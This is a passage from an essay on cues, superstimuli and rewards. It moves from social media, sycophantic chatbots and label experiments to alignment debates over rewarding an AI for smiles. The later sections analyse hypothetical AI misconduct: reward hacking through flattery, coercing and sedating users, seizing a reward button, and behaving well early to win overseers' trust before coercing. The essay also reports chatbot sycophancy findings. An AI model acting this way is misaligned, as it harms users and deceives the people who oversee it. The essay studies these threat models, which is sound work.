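The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those that followed after the user was done. If S would be negative, the considered self doesn't open the app at all. With v̄ at 1.5, W at 1 and q at 0.9, a platform that makes its content steadily more moreish gets these results:

| Moreishness, p | Items per visit | Value of the visit to the user |
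|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, since the user quits | 0 |

The longest visits are worth nothing to the user, and if the content were slightly more moreish, the user would leave for good. A platform could also reach 15 items with no moreishness by making its content interesting for longer, with q at about 0.93, and each visit would then be worth 7.5. Both kinds of visit are the same length, so a platform that measures only time can't tell them apart. In another example, more moreish content is also more valuable, as a gripping novel may be. The user is then best off with some moreishness, but less than the amount that maximizes time.

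The model assumes that the considered self is right about what the person wants. It also treats the strength of moreishness as fixed, so disappointment never weakens the pull of the next item. The impulsive self is therefore much like an animal in the cue view, and the considered self protects itself by staying away, as Byrnes's non-smoker does. People who delete an app they use for hours a day fit this description. They also fit a correction view in which the check works slowly, since they might stop wanting to look after enough bad evenings.

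### People who would rather the platform did not exist

In Kleinberg's model, a user who leaves a platform loses only its content. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studies users who also lose socially by leaving. The researchers ran experiments with real incentives on college students' use of TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, the platforms benefited the students. When the researchers also counted the harm that a popular platform does to people who aren't on it, the benefit became a loss. For each platform, a large share of active users preferred that it not exist.

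Both results can hold at once. Suppose that, over a month, a student would be $10 worse off using Instagram with everyone else than if it didn't exist, but $60 worse off being the only one not using it, because they would miss invitations and jokes. The student would use Instagram daily and want $50 to quit alone, but would also pay up to $10 for it to disappear. Bursztyn and colleagues give social exclusion as an example of how being inactive can make people worse off.

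This explanation of heavy use differs from the one the word "superstimulus" suggests. The student doesn't have to find the feed especially attractive. They want to stay included, and they really would be excluded if they left while others stayed, so the drive is responding to something close to the state it tracks. The platform has changed what a person must do to keep their place in the group. Unlike a gull sitting on a wooden egg, the student gains something real, even if only because others have joined too.

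One can go further and argue that social media, like the telephone, mostly gives people real social goods, whereas a painted stick supplies only the cue. A like on a photograph of a new baby usually comes from someone who is glad about the baby, even though giving it takes as little effort as a nod across a room. People also choose to follow accounts that share their values, and Milli's participants slightly preferred their ranked tweets overall.

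The argument is strong for messages and likes between friends, which still signal real approval, but weaker for hours of videos by strangers. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people whom researchers paid or persuaded to stay off social media were no less happy, and some were happier. This suggests they hadn't lost much that they needed. But leaving a platform removes both friends' messages and strangers' videos, so a small average effect could combine a loss from missing the messages with a gain from avoiding the videos.

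### Chatbots that flatter

A chatbot can praise someone without any person involved. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. It arises partly because companies train models on people's approval. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the effects on users, citing work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that models endorse users' questionable accounts of events far more often than other people do. They also found that sycophantic models made people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the model.

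In one of Cheng's experiments, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. The flattery therefore worked as a reward while damaging a relationship that could provide real approval.

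People who prefer flattering answers may still want praise only when it is deserved. Participants who rated the flattering answers as better had apparently mistaken them for good judgement. Someone who wants an honest opinion and believes they have received a favourable one will be as pleased as someone who only wants to hear nice things. Anderson and colleagues describe reported cases in which people who were sliding into delusions asked the chatbot for a sanity check, trying to find out whether its approval was justified, and it went on encouraging them. Users have also complained that models were too flattering and, later, that they were cold.

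People may also be willing to use a chatbot again without preferring it to other people. The more serious possibility is that the chatbot makes people less rewarding by comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim et al., 2026) describes such an effect. Someone used to a listener that always agrees may find friends harder to return to, because friends get bored, disagree and want to talk about themselves. A diet drink, by contrast, doesn't make sugar taste worse, and a person who stops using saccharin can go back to fruit.

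Praise from a chatbot in a private conversation does not raise the user's social standing, since nobody else hears it, and it does not come from a human admirer. Its appeal shows that the drive for approval can respond without a gain in standing or a human's admiration. The drive may respond to the words alone or to a half-belief that the chatbot means them, depending on what the user thinks the chatbot is.

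## Whether knowing that a cue is false weakens its pull

A chatbot's praise contains the same words whether or not the reader thinks anyone means them. An experimenter can therefore give two groups the same message, picture or drink, tell one group it is genuine and the other it is artificial, and compare their responses. Of the three views, only the learned-concept view predicts that people who think it is artificial will immediately want it less.

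### Sympathy from a person or a machine

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and read a sympathetic reply written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive than the others did, and felt better after reading it.

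In the first study, the two groups' average empathy ratings differed by 0.34 standard deviations (d = 0.34). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed a human wrote the reply would give the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label had no effect. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 people and a different AI model, and found a d of 0.47. The average rating was 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label, so replies kept most of their appeal when people were told that an AI wrote them.

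According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference when a reply only showed that the writer understood the situation, but it mattered when the reply claimed to share the person's feelings or to care about them. A general dislike of AI should have lowered the ratings of all these replies. The learned-concept view explains the pattern better, because a reader can see from the words whether a reply shows understanding, but sympathy is sincere only if someone feels it.

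Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied both who wrote a reply and whether it was labeled as human or AI. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but the AI label made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by both kinds of reply, as *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes. The AI label therefore reduced how heard people felt by about as much as the AI's better replies increased it.

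Rubin's group also offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. Nautilus reports that 40 per cent were willing to wait up to two years for the human reply, though presumably nobody had to wait that long. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an early version of the research, found no differences between the waiting times. People weighing the delay against the benefit would probably have been less willing to accept longer waits, so this suggests that many answered on principle.

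Some participants chose to wait so that a person would read about their experience, even though that person would not reply. They gave up the cue entirely so that someone would know what had happened to them, and the cue view doesn't explain that choice. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people value empathy because it indicates how close someone is to them and how committed that person will be in future. A machine's sympathy indicates little about either.

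### Choosing people but preferring the machine's replies

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, found that what people choose can differ from what they enjoy. Participants imagined a series of events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in the night. For each event, they picked a card from one of two decks, truthfully labelled "human" and "AI", and read a reply from that source.

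Participants picked the human deck in 57, 58 and 62 per cent of trials in three studies. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies, where undergraduate assistants had written the human replies. When the researchers used human replies selected for their quality, the AI's advantage shrank to about 0.2 points.

Someone who chose only by how earlier replies had felt should have come to favour the AI deck. The preference for humans therefore seems to depend on what people think a reply is, as the learned-concept view predicts. But the preference was mild, and in the first study a quarter of participants chose the AI more often than not.

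### Praise that people know is empty

An experiment on flattery found that labelling advice as AI-written can lower people's opinion of the adviser without weakening the advice's influence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 801 people to imagine themselves in a conflict in which users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply, supposedly written by a person or by an AI, that either took their side or criticised them. Those who thought an AI had written it rated its quality about 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale and were less inclined to ask the same source again. But flattery made people feel about 1.5 points more "in the right", and this effect did not differ significantly between the two supposed sources.

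These participants knew that the approval came from a machine, but not that it was worthless. People in the same series of experiments often described flattering models as objective or fair. To test the effect of praise that people know is empty, an experimenter has to tell them that it does not depend on what they did.

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer. One group received supposedly sincere praise, another received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and a third received neutral comments. The second group felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than the third group did. Their responses were much like those of the group that believed the praise was sincere.

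Each group had only about 14 people, so this result supports the cue view less strongly than it seems to. Zhao calculated that an experiment needs about 137 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.34. Fogg and Nass would therefore probably have missed an effect of belief as large as the one in Rubin's first study. Their experiment shows that praise can keep some of its effect when people know it is empty, but not that it keeps all of it.

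Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed a broader theory called Computers Are Social Actors. They argued that a computer's social cues set off the same automatic responses as a person's, whatever the user knows about computers, because only living creatures behaved socially for most of human evolution. In an experiment published in 1994, a computer taught people some facts and praised its own teaching. People rated its performance at 5.6 on average when they answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on an identical one next door, as if they were being polite to the first computer.

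Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated this experiment with 132 people instead of about 20. The average was 5.7 on both computers (d = −0.03). Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new. If so, experience can remove the response, contrary to the original theory. But people today may be equally polite on both computers because they assume the two are connected.

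The failed replication was about politeness towards a computer, not pleasure in its praise, so it weakens the theory behind the flattery experiment without contradicting the experiment's result. The failed replication also may not apply to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will keep treating chatbots socially because chatbots are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer.

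### Photographs presented as artificial

*Real is the new sexy* (Marini, Ansani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether believing that a pictured person is real affects sexual arousal. Heterosexual men and women (108 in total) saw 60 pictures of models in underwear, half presented as photographs and half as images of people who did not exist. All were real photographs, and each appeared under both labels for different participants. People reported more arousal when they thought the model was real (d = 0.43).

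According to the paper's text, the "real" pictures were more arousing, but a table lists the higher averages under "AI". The column of averages is probably mislabelled, since the abstract and discussion agree with the text. If so, on a scale from 1 (no arousal) to 6, men's average was 3.33 for supposedly real models and 3.09 for supposedly artificial ones, and women's averages were 2.17 and 1.96. Measured from 1, the AI label reduced men's arousal by about 10 per cent and women's by about 18 per cent.

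Marini and colleagues suggest that real people are more arousing because a viewer could in principle become intimate with them. This fits the view that people want a partner, although the viewer has almost no chance of meeting the model either way. They also suggest that artificial people may seem uncanny. If that is the reason, the label added an unpleasant feeling and may have left the original attraction intact.

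Participants reported their own arousal and knew which pictures were supposed to be artificial, so some may have given the answers they thought appropriate. Bodily measures would help, but the evidence from other emotions is mixed. Marini and colleagues describe an experiment in which people said film clips affected them more when presented as documentary rather than fiction, but their bodily arousal did not differ significantly. In later experiments, unpleasant pictures produced weaker bodily responses when people thought they were fake.

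### One milkshake with two labels

In one experiment, a milkshake's label changed people's hormonal response but not what they reported. In *Mind Over Milkshakes*, Crum, Corbin and colleagues (2011) gave 46 people the same 380-calorie shake twice, a week apart, labeled once as an "indulgent" 620-calorie shake and once as a "sensible" 140-calorie one. They measured ghrelin, a hormone that the stomach releases when it is empty and that makes people hungry. Ghrelin normally falls after a meal. It fell steeply after the "indulgent" shake but stayed flat or rose slightly after the "sensible" one.

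An expectation therefore seems to have influenced a gut signal, so the gut's check on taste may not be fully independent of belief. Small's work with maltodextrin drinks showed that people can also learn from gut signals about calories they are unaware of, so belief can't be the only influence.

The shake study is weak evidence about reward, however. The label had no significant effect on how tasty people found the drink or how hungry they said they were, and Crum and colleagues did not measure how much people ate afterwards. The main result is also fragile, because it came from 46 people and was only just significant (p = 0.04). WBUR's *Mindset Can Boost Metabolism?* (2014) was sceptical of the popular conclusion that thinking of food as a treat could reduce later hunger and burn more calories.

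Other experiments that Crum and colleagues cite did find effects on liking and eating. People enjoyed strawberry yoghurt less when its label said "low-fat". They also tended to eat less after a snack they believed was high in calories, however many it actually contained.

### How much the belief matters

The label effects on sympathetic replies and sexual pictures are similar in size, with d between about 0.3 and 0.5. These results fit neither the strict cue view, which predicts no effect, nor a strong learned-concept view, which predicts that most of the appeal should disappear.

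The true effect of belief may be somewhat larger, because people do not fully believe labels. In Rubin's studies, participants who suspected that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found it less empathic. Suppose people given the human label thought it 80 per cent likely that a person wrote the reply, and people given the AI label thought it 10 per cent likely. The labels would then have changed belief by only 70 percentage points, and an effect of 0.34 would imply an effect of about 0.49 (0.34/0.7) if people fully believed the labels, which is still moderate.

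A small average drop could mean that everyone cares a little about whether a reply is sincere, or that a minority cares a great deal and the rest not at all. The researchers could find out which is true by giving each person many replies under both labels.

A label may also change a response without changing what the reward is attached to. Someone who expects little from an AI may skim its reply and take in less of the cue, just as someone who looks away from a picture is less aroused by it. In 2006 Leonard Lee, Shane Frederick and Dan Ariely offered people beer with a few drops of vinegar in it. People who heard about the vinegar before tasting were much less likely to prefer it to ordinary beer, but hearing about it afterwards made little difference. The information evidently changed how the beer tasted, not just people's opinion of it.

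The same comparison would help with praise and sympathy. If people felt less comforted after learning that a machine had written a reply they had already read, inattention could not explain the drop. Everyday experience suggests that this happens with compliments. Learning that a friend was paid to admire your cooking can spoil a remark that pleased you last week. Labels also mattered mainly for replies expressing care, which is evidence against inattention because a reader who skims should miss signs of understanding too.

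### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an extreme case of false cues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Once inside, they would think the experience was real. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in. He argued that they want to actually do certain things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have the experience of doing so.

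People might refuse simply because they prefer the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that their life so far had taken place in such a machine, and that they could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he told them they were really in prison, 87 per cent chose to stay, and 50 per cent did when he told them they were really a rich artist in Monaco.

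De Brigard concluded that attachment to the status quo explains much of the reluctance to enter Nozick's machine. But his results are consistent with people also valuing contact with reality. If the experiences are equally good, someone who enters the machine loses both contact with reality and their familiar life, while someone who leaves it gains contact with reality but loses their familiar life. A nearly even split on whether to leave therefore means that a typical person values the two about equally.

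Such choices are evidence about what people value on reflection, and some of De Brigard's students would apparently give up a familiar life for a real one they knew nothing about. But the choices are poor evidence about drives, because they have no real consequences and combine food, sex, friendship and everything else in a single decision. A person whose innate rewards all depended on cues might still refuse the machine, because the thought of floating in a tank is unpleasant now. Refusing also doesn't show that the person would be unhappy inside. The machine would supply every cue and satisfy every check, and the person would believe that it was all real, so on all three views they would be content there.

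## The argument that an AI rewarded for smiles would want smiles

An AI rewarded for human smiles could earn a lot of reward by putting people into Nozick's machine, because everyone inside would be content. The worry that such an AI would pursue smiles and neglect the people smiling predates today's AI systems and goes back to a dispute between Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

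In 2001 Hibbard published a plan for making intelligent machines safe. He thought nobody could resolve the ambiguities in rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, so he preferred reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to get more reward. Yudkowsky (2006) quotes the central passage in the email *Re: Two draft papers*. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build these recognisers into more intelligent machines, which would get a positive reward when people were happy and a negative one when they were unhappy. Hibbard described the result as "unconditional love for all humans". In effect, he proposed an innate reward with expressions of happiness as its cues and happiness as the state it tracked.

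Yudkowsky criticised the plan in a draft book chapter in 2006. According to *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained this way would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human face. If it did, a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

Hibbard replied that this scenario contradicts itself, because the machine in it can control a galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a person. He wrote that even simple networks can learn that difference, and that machines will recognise human expressions better than people do by the time anyone can build a superintelligence.

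He had also revised the plan in 2004. One set of learning processes would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward. A second set would learn how to behave, and its reward would be happiness as judged by the first set. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, since a machine might count tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing with it. In *Magical Categories* (2008), he then made two separate arguments, one about which concept of a smile the machine would learn and the other about what it would do even with a perfect concept.

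### Many concepts fit the same smiles

Yudkowsky introduces the problem of concepts with a story that may not be true and whose source he never found. Army researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then correctly sorted 100 photographs it had not seen, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The extra 100 photographs had the same difference in weather, so testing on them didn't reveal the mistake.

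Hibbard called this a failure of intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way on the same photographs. Any program can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but deciding which pictures belong together takes a rule that the pictures don't contain. The same network would have succeeded if the researchers had wanted a weather detector.

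*Magical Categories* makes the point with a small set of examples. An AI learns from the labelled pictures in the first row and later sees new ones, which it could sort in either of the ways below.

| Pictures | Counted as smiles | Not counted as smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Smiles 1, 2 and 3 | Frowns 1, 2, 3 and 5; cats 1 and 2; boat 1; car 1 |
| New pictures, sorted as the designer wants | Smile 4 | Frowns 6 and 7; cats 3 and 4; galaxies 1 and 2; nanofactories 1 and 2; molecular smiley faces 1 and 2 |
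| New pictures, sorted another way | Smile 4; molecular smiley faces 1 and 2 | Frowns 6 and 7; cats 3 and 4; galaxies 1 and 2; nanofactories 1 and 2 |

Both ways of sorting fit the training examples perfectly, and so does every other way. Each of the 11 new pictures can get one of two labels, which gives 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways to sort them. A real learning algorithm has a built-in bias toward some rules over others, and this bias determines which sorting it produces, so the designer can't predict the result from the training examples alone.

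Hibbard gave his best answer in an email of 15 June 2006. People constantly rely on one another to classify things in the same way, and nearly all of them agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. Hibbard argued that an intelligent machine would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for classifying things as people do.

Language models have since given considerable support to Hibbard's view. *Here's two different ways an AI can turn out unfriendly* notes that GPT-4 could already explain why pumping isolated people full of opioids should not count as making them happy. Quintin Pope, who worked on shard theory with Turner, gives a general reason to expect this in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He argues that real data occupy only a small part of the space of possible data, and that AI systems trained mostly on human writing will resemble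 people more than the vast number of possible minds suggests. The figure of 2,048 therefore makes the problem look harder than it is for a learner that already knows a lot about people.

But a machine can learn a consensus only where one exists. Yudkowsky points out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach an AI whether it is murder to switch off the life support of someone with severe brain damage, because nobody in ancient Greece had to decide that. A powerful AI would itself create many such new cases.

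### A perfect smile detector

In his other argument, Yudkowsky assumes a detector that agrees with Hibbard about every human expression. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the AI seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire a person's face into a permanent smile and start making copies of the face. The detector would classify these faces correctly, because they really would be smiling.

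Of the two examples, the molecular smiley face is closer to a superstimulus. Like the red rod that Tinbergen showed to gull chicks, it is an artificial object that triggers a response even though it is unlike anything that shaped that response. It doesn't need to trigger a stronger response than a human face does. If each one counts as a smile and is very easy to make, a machine can get more reward from a trillion of them than from all the people on Earth. A wired face is more like saccharin, which activates a normally working sweet receptor without supplying sugar. The smile is real, but the happiness it normally signals is missing.

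More intelligence would not solve either problem by itself. A chick that could tell a rod from its parent might still peck at the rod, and people who use contraception know that sex evolved for reproduction. Similarly, an AI could know that a wired face belongs to a miserable person. Its intelligence would help it reject false smiles if it wanted people to be happy, but would help it make more smiles if smiles were what it wanted. *Here's two different ways an AI can turn out unfriendly* places the difficulty in getting an AI to pursue the right concept rather than in getting it to understand that concept.

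Hibbard suggested further rules for the reward, such as counting dead people as maximally unhappy. Suppose three people have happiness scores of 8, 6 and 1 out of 10, for an average of 5. If the unhappiest person dies and drops out of the count, the average rises to 7. If that person counts as 0 instead, the average falls to about 4.7, so the machine no longer gains from the death. Hibbard also wanted the machine to model what makes each person happy in the long term, which would make a forced smile worth much less. Yudkowsky compared these rules to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. That seems too harsh on the rule about long-term happiness, which is much closer to what people want than a smile is. But the machine would still have to learn about long-term happiness from something it can observe, such as people's faces or what they say.

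### Help, flattery and coercion

A reward can work well for a weak agent and badly for a strong one. Suppose an assistant's reward is the number of times its user smiles per hour, and it can follow one of three policies. The benefit to the user is on an arbitrary scale.

| Policy | What the assistant must be able to do | Smiles per hour | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the user's work | The work | 6 | +5 |
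| Flatter the user | Predict what the user likes to hear | 9 | −1 |
| Coerce the user by fixing their face in a smile | Physically control the user | 60 | −100 |

At first the assistant can only help, either well or badly. Good help benefits the user more and gets more smiles, so anyone who tests the reward at this stage will conclude that it measures benefit. Once the assistant can predict what the user likes to hear, flattery gets the most smiles, and the user's benefit drops from +5 to −1. Once it has physical control, coercion gets the most smiles.

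The assistant can gain from coercion even if success is uncertain. If it succeeds with probability s, and its owners switch it off when it fails, it can expect 60 × s smiles an hour. This exceeds the 9 an hour from flattery when s is above 0.15. An assistant that counted only smiles would therefore try coercion while it was still likely to fail. If it also counted smiles far in the future, it would have a reason to wait for better odds.

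An alert user can make flattery less rewarding than honest help. Suppose the user sees through a flattering remark with probability d and then doesn't smile. Flattery now produces 9(1 − d) smiles an hour, which is fewer than the 6 from honest help when d is above one third. But a check like this works only while the agent can't control the signal it depends on. It fails against coercion, because a user whose face is fixed in a smile can't stop smiling.

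Early good behaviour may also be misleading. A commenter on *Magical Categories* pointed out that an AI that wanted smiles would get hardly any of them from pleasing its programmers, so its main reason to behave well would be to win their trust. For example, if the assistant helped for 1,000 hours and then coerced people for 10,000, it would get 6,000 smiles from helping, about 1 per cent of the total, and 600,000 from coercing.

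### Rewards from the world and from the user

David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, have revived a plan much like Hibbard's. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI will have to learn mainly from its own experience, because an AI trained on human judgement can't discover anything that its judges fail to appreciate.

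They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it is tasty gives a grounded reward, but an expert who approves of the recipe after only reading it does not. They list many possible signals, including exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profit, pleasure and likes.

No single signal would suit every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine them to fit the user's goal. In a simple version for someone who wants to get fitter, the reward r might be

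r = w₁ × steps + w₂ × hours of sleep − w₃ × resting heart rate.

The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to raise that satisfaction. If the assistant pushed the user to walk until exhausted, the user would complain and the weight on steps would fall. The user's satisfaction would check the cruder cues, much as the gut's glucose signal checks sweetness. Hibbard's 2004 revision also had two layers, with people's responses training the part that supplied the reward.

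Silver and Sutton apply this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns all the Earth's resources into paperclips. They expect signs of human concern to change the reward long before that happens, though they add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that a system with the overall goal of human well-being and an understanding of people's signals of distress and happiness would adapt as soon as its paperclips began to cause distress. He also said he did not claim to have the answers.

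Steven Byrnes objected in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an AI could raise such a reward by forcing people to give good feedback, or by altering them to show more happiness and less distress. It could also increase a user's step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker.

In the three-policy example, counting distress as Silver proposes rules out crude coercion, but Byrnes's objection still applies to coercion that hides the distress. Suppose that each sign of distress cancels 10 smiles, and that a coerced user shows 20 such signs an hour. Coercion now scores 60 − 200 = −140, far below honest help. But if the assistant also sedates the user so that no distress shows, coercion scores 60 again and is the best policy.

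Byrnes interprets the two-layer proposal as a system that chooses among a large family of rewards, each made by weighting perhaps 100 measurements differently. He argues that a clever method of choosing doesn't help if every reward in the family would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible. That every reward would do this is a strong claim, and Byrnes supports it with examples and an invitation to propose a reward he can't find a flaw in.

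Silver and Sutton don't need a reward that is safe at any level of power, however, if people can keep correcting it. Byrnes accepts that developers do this successfully today. For example, an AI-controlled boat in the racing game *Coast Runners* scored points by spinning in circles while on fire, and developers can fix this by rewarding it for passing checkpoints along the course instead. He expects such corrections to fail once an AI can foresee that its developers might change it or switch it off, and can plan around them. Silver and Sutton had already argued that learning from the physical world takes time, since even a drug designed with AI still needs trials. That would slow an AI's progress and give people longer to notice a problem, but it wouldn't help them notice one that the AI was hiding.

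Commercial success would not settle the disagreement. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes describes an owner who presses a reward button only after money earned by an AI has safely arrived. He thinks this would work well until the AI could seize the button, and compares it to rationing an addictive drug. It would work less well for AI safety research, because the AI would learn to convince people with bad arguments.

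Sutton responded to Byrnes on X on 25 April 2025. In public talks, he has questioned whether people should try to control what AI wants. In one that Byrnes quotes, he asked why people already feel threatened by AIs that don't exist yet. At a 2023 panel, he doubted that AI systems must always share human goals and suggested that some might be more like free individuals than tools (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *What is the future of AI alignment?*). He told a Shanghai conference that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025).

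If Sutton is right that people needn't control an AI's goals, it matters less whether a reward produces the intended ones. But he and Silver also proposed their scheme as a way for users to steer an AI reliably, and Byrnes objects to that claim. Byrnes also points out that Silver and Sutton were themselves reasoning about AIs that did not yet exist.

Silver now runs a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build such agents without any human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Byrnes thinks today's language models seem kind largely because they learned to imitate human writing, and he does not expect an agent trained only by reward to be kind by default. Such an agent would also start without the human consensus about what counts as a smile that Hibbard's best answer depends on.

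### What a trained agent would come to want

The three-policy example ranks policies by reward, but it doesn't show that training would produce an agent that wants reward or smiles. In 2022 Alex Turner challenged other researchers to explain what would go wrong in a hypothetical scenario. A capable network controls a robot, and a trainer watches the robot through a webcam. The trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot's activities make the trainer smile, and continues until the robot is generally intelligent.

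Turner thought two common predictions were unlikely: that the AI would kill the trainer and press the reward button forever, and that it would paralyse the trainer's face into a smile. His *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues, as shard theory does, that reward shapes what an agent wants without having to be the thing it wants. The AI might therefore learn many separate tendencies, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby. Turner still expected something to go wrong, but he could imagine outcomes that were bad without being horrible.

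The main reply was that training favours compact networks. A general planner with one simple goal takes up less of a network than a long list of habits, so training should tend to find the planner. Its goal would have to match the reward almost perfectly during training, though it might not be smiles. Turner and others answered that a compact network could also generate different goals in different situations, and that people, the only general intelligences then known, do not make every decision by searching for the best way to achieve one simple goal. Neither side had an experiment that could settle the question.

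Another reply tried to predict the agent's goal from the order of events. Something amuses the trainer, who smiles and then presses the button. The agent is likely to start valuing an early step, because it can influence that step before it understands the later ones. It may keep valuing that step even after it understands the button. On this account, a tactic ten times as rewarding as the established one would replace it, while one only 1.1 times as rewarding might not. In the three-policy example, coercion earns ten times as many smiles as help, so it would replace help if the agent ever tried it. Flattery earns 1.5 times as many, so it is less clear whether it would.

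It therefore matters whether the agent would ever press the button. One respondent argued that a language model wouldn't need to stumble on the button, because it has read about AIs that seize their rewards. It might press the button because AIs in such stories do, and the reward would then strengthen the behaviour. Turner replied that knowing about a reward is not the same as wanting it, since he knows about his own brain's reward centre and doesn't mainly care about it. That distinction is right, but a single press could start to make pressing the button a habit.

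Several people who had used such scenarios also said they never meant them as forecasts. One explained that the face-paralysing AI stands for a class of bad outcomes that nobody yet knows how to rule out. That claim is more modest than the one Turner attacked, and his argument does not refute it. But the modest claim also gives much less reason to expect an AI to pursue smiles in particular.

The result could also be a mixture. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the writer Scott Alexander suggests that most children whose parents punish stealing learn both to dislike stealing and to avoid getting caught. An agent rewarded for smiles might similarly come to care to some degree about both people's pleasure and how their faces look. Once it could coerce people, its behavior would depend on which concern was stronger.

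More training would not reliably improve the mixture, because the designer faces the same dilemma about when learning should stop that Byrnes discusses in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Continued updates risk teaching the AI to force smiles, while stopping early risks leaving it with a concept of a smile that includes molecular smiley faces, so Yudkowsky's two arguments support opposite choices about when to stop.

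### Ice cream and bear fat

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human tastes as evidence that a creature's wants are hard to predict from its training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody who knew only what human ancestors needed to eat would have foreseen ice cream. Yudkowsky has suggested that an outside observer would sooner predict a taste for bear fat with honey and salt, which is rich in everything the ancestors sought. People instead buy ice cream, which is frozen, although cold was not a sign of nourishment. If an AI's wants are as loosely related to its training, its developers could not foresee them either.

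In a simpler version of the example, people love ice cream because it contains more sugar and fat than anything their ancestors could get. Critics objected that honey on animal fat contains more of both, and Yudkowsky conceded the point. Ice cream is typically about 20 per cent sugar and 10 to 15 per cent fat, whereas a mixture of equal weights of honey and rendered fat is roughly 40 per cent sugar and 50 per cent fat. The appeal of ice cream must therefore also depend on something besides the amount of sugar and fat, such as its coldness, its texture or the proportions of its ingredients. The concession weakens the idea that people always prefer the most exaggerated cue, but it fits the claim that tastes are hard to predict.

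People liked bear fat more than the argument suggests. After a tasting of bear fat with honey and salt, three of the six people who gave a verdict preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one called it a tie. If the two foods were equally good, there would be a 50% chance that at least three of the five people with a preference would choose ice cream, so the result is no evidence that people like ice cream more. Ice cream may be popular as much because cows are plentiful as because people prefer its taste. The imaginary observer would have been right that people like sweet, fatty food, and wrong mainly about the temperature at which they eat it.

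A prediction that accurate is good enough for food, but it may not be for a powerful AI, because a small error about what the AI wants can make a large difference to what it does. "It wants people to smile" and "it wants people to be happy" are also similar predictions, and the AI would behave the same way in either case until it could control people's faces.

Pope rejects the comparison with evolution. In his view, people like ice cream because they ate it and found it rewarding within their own lifetimes. Their ancestors, who never tasted it, did not crave it. Evolution built a reward for sweet and fatty tastes, and each person's brain then learned from that reward which foods provide it. On this account, liking ice cream is not a failure of learning, and developers who don't want an AI to do something should avoid rewarding it for doing so.

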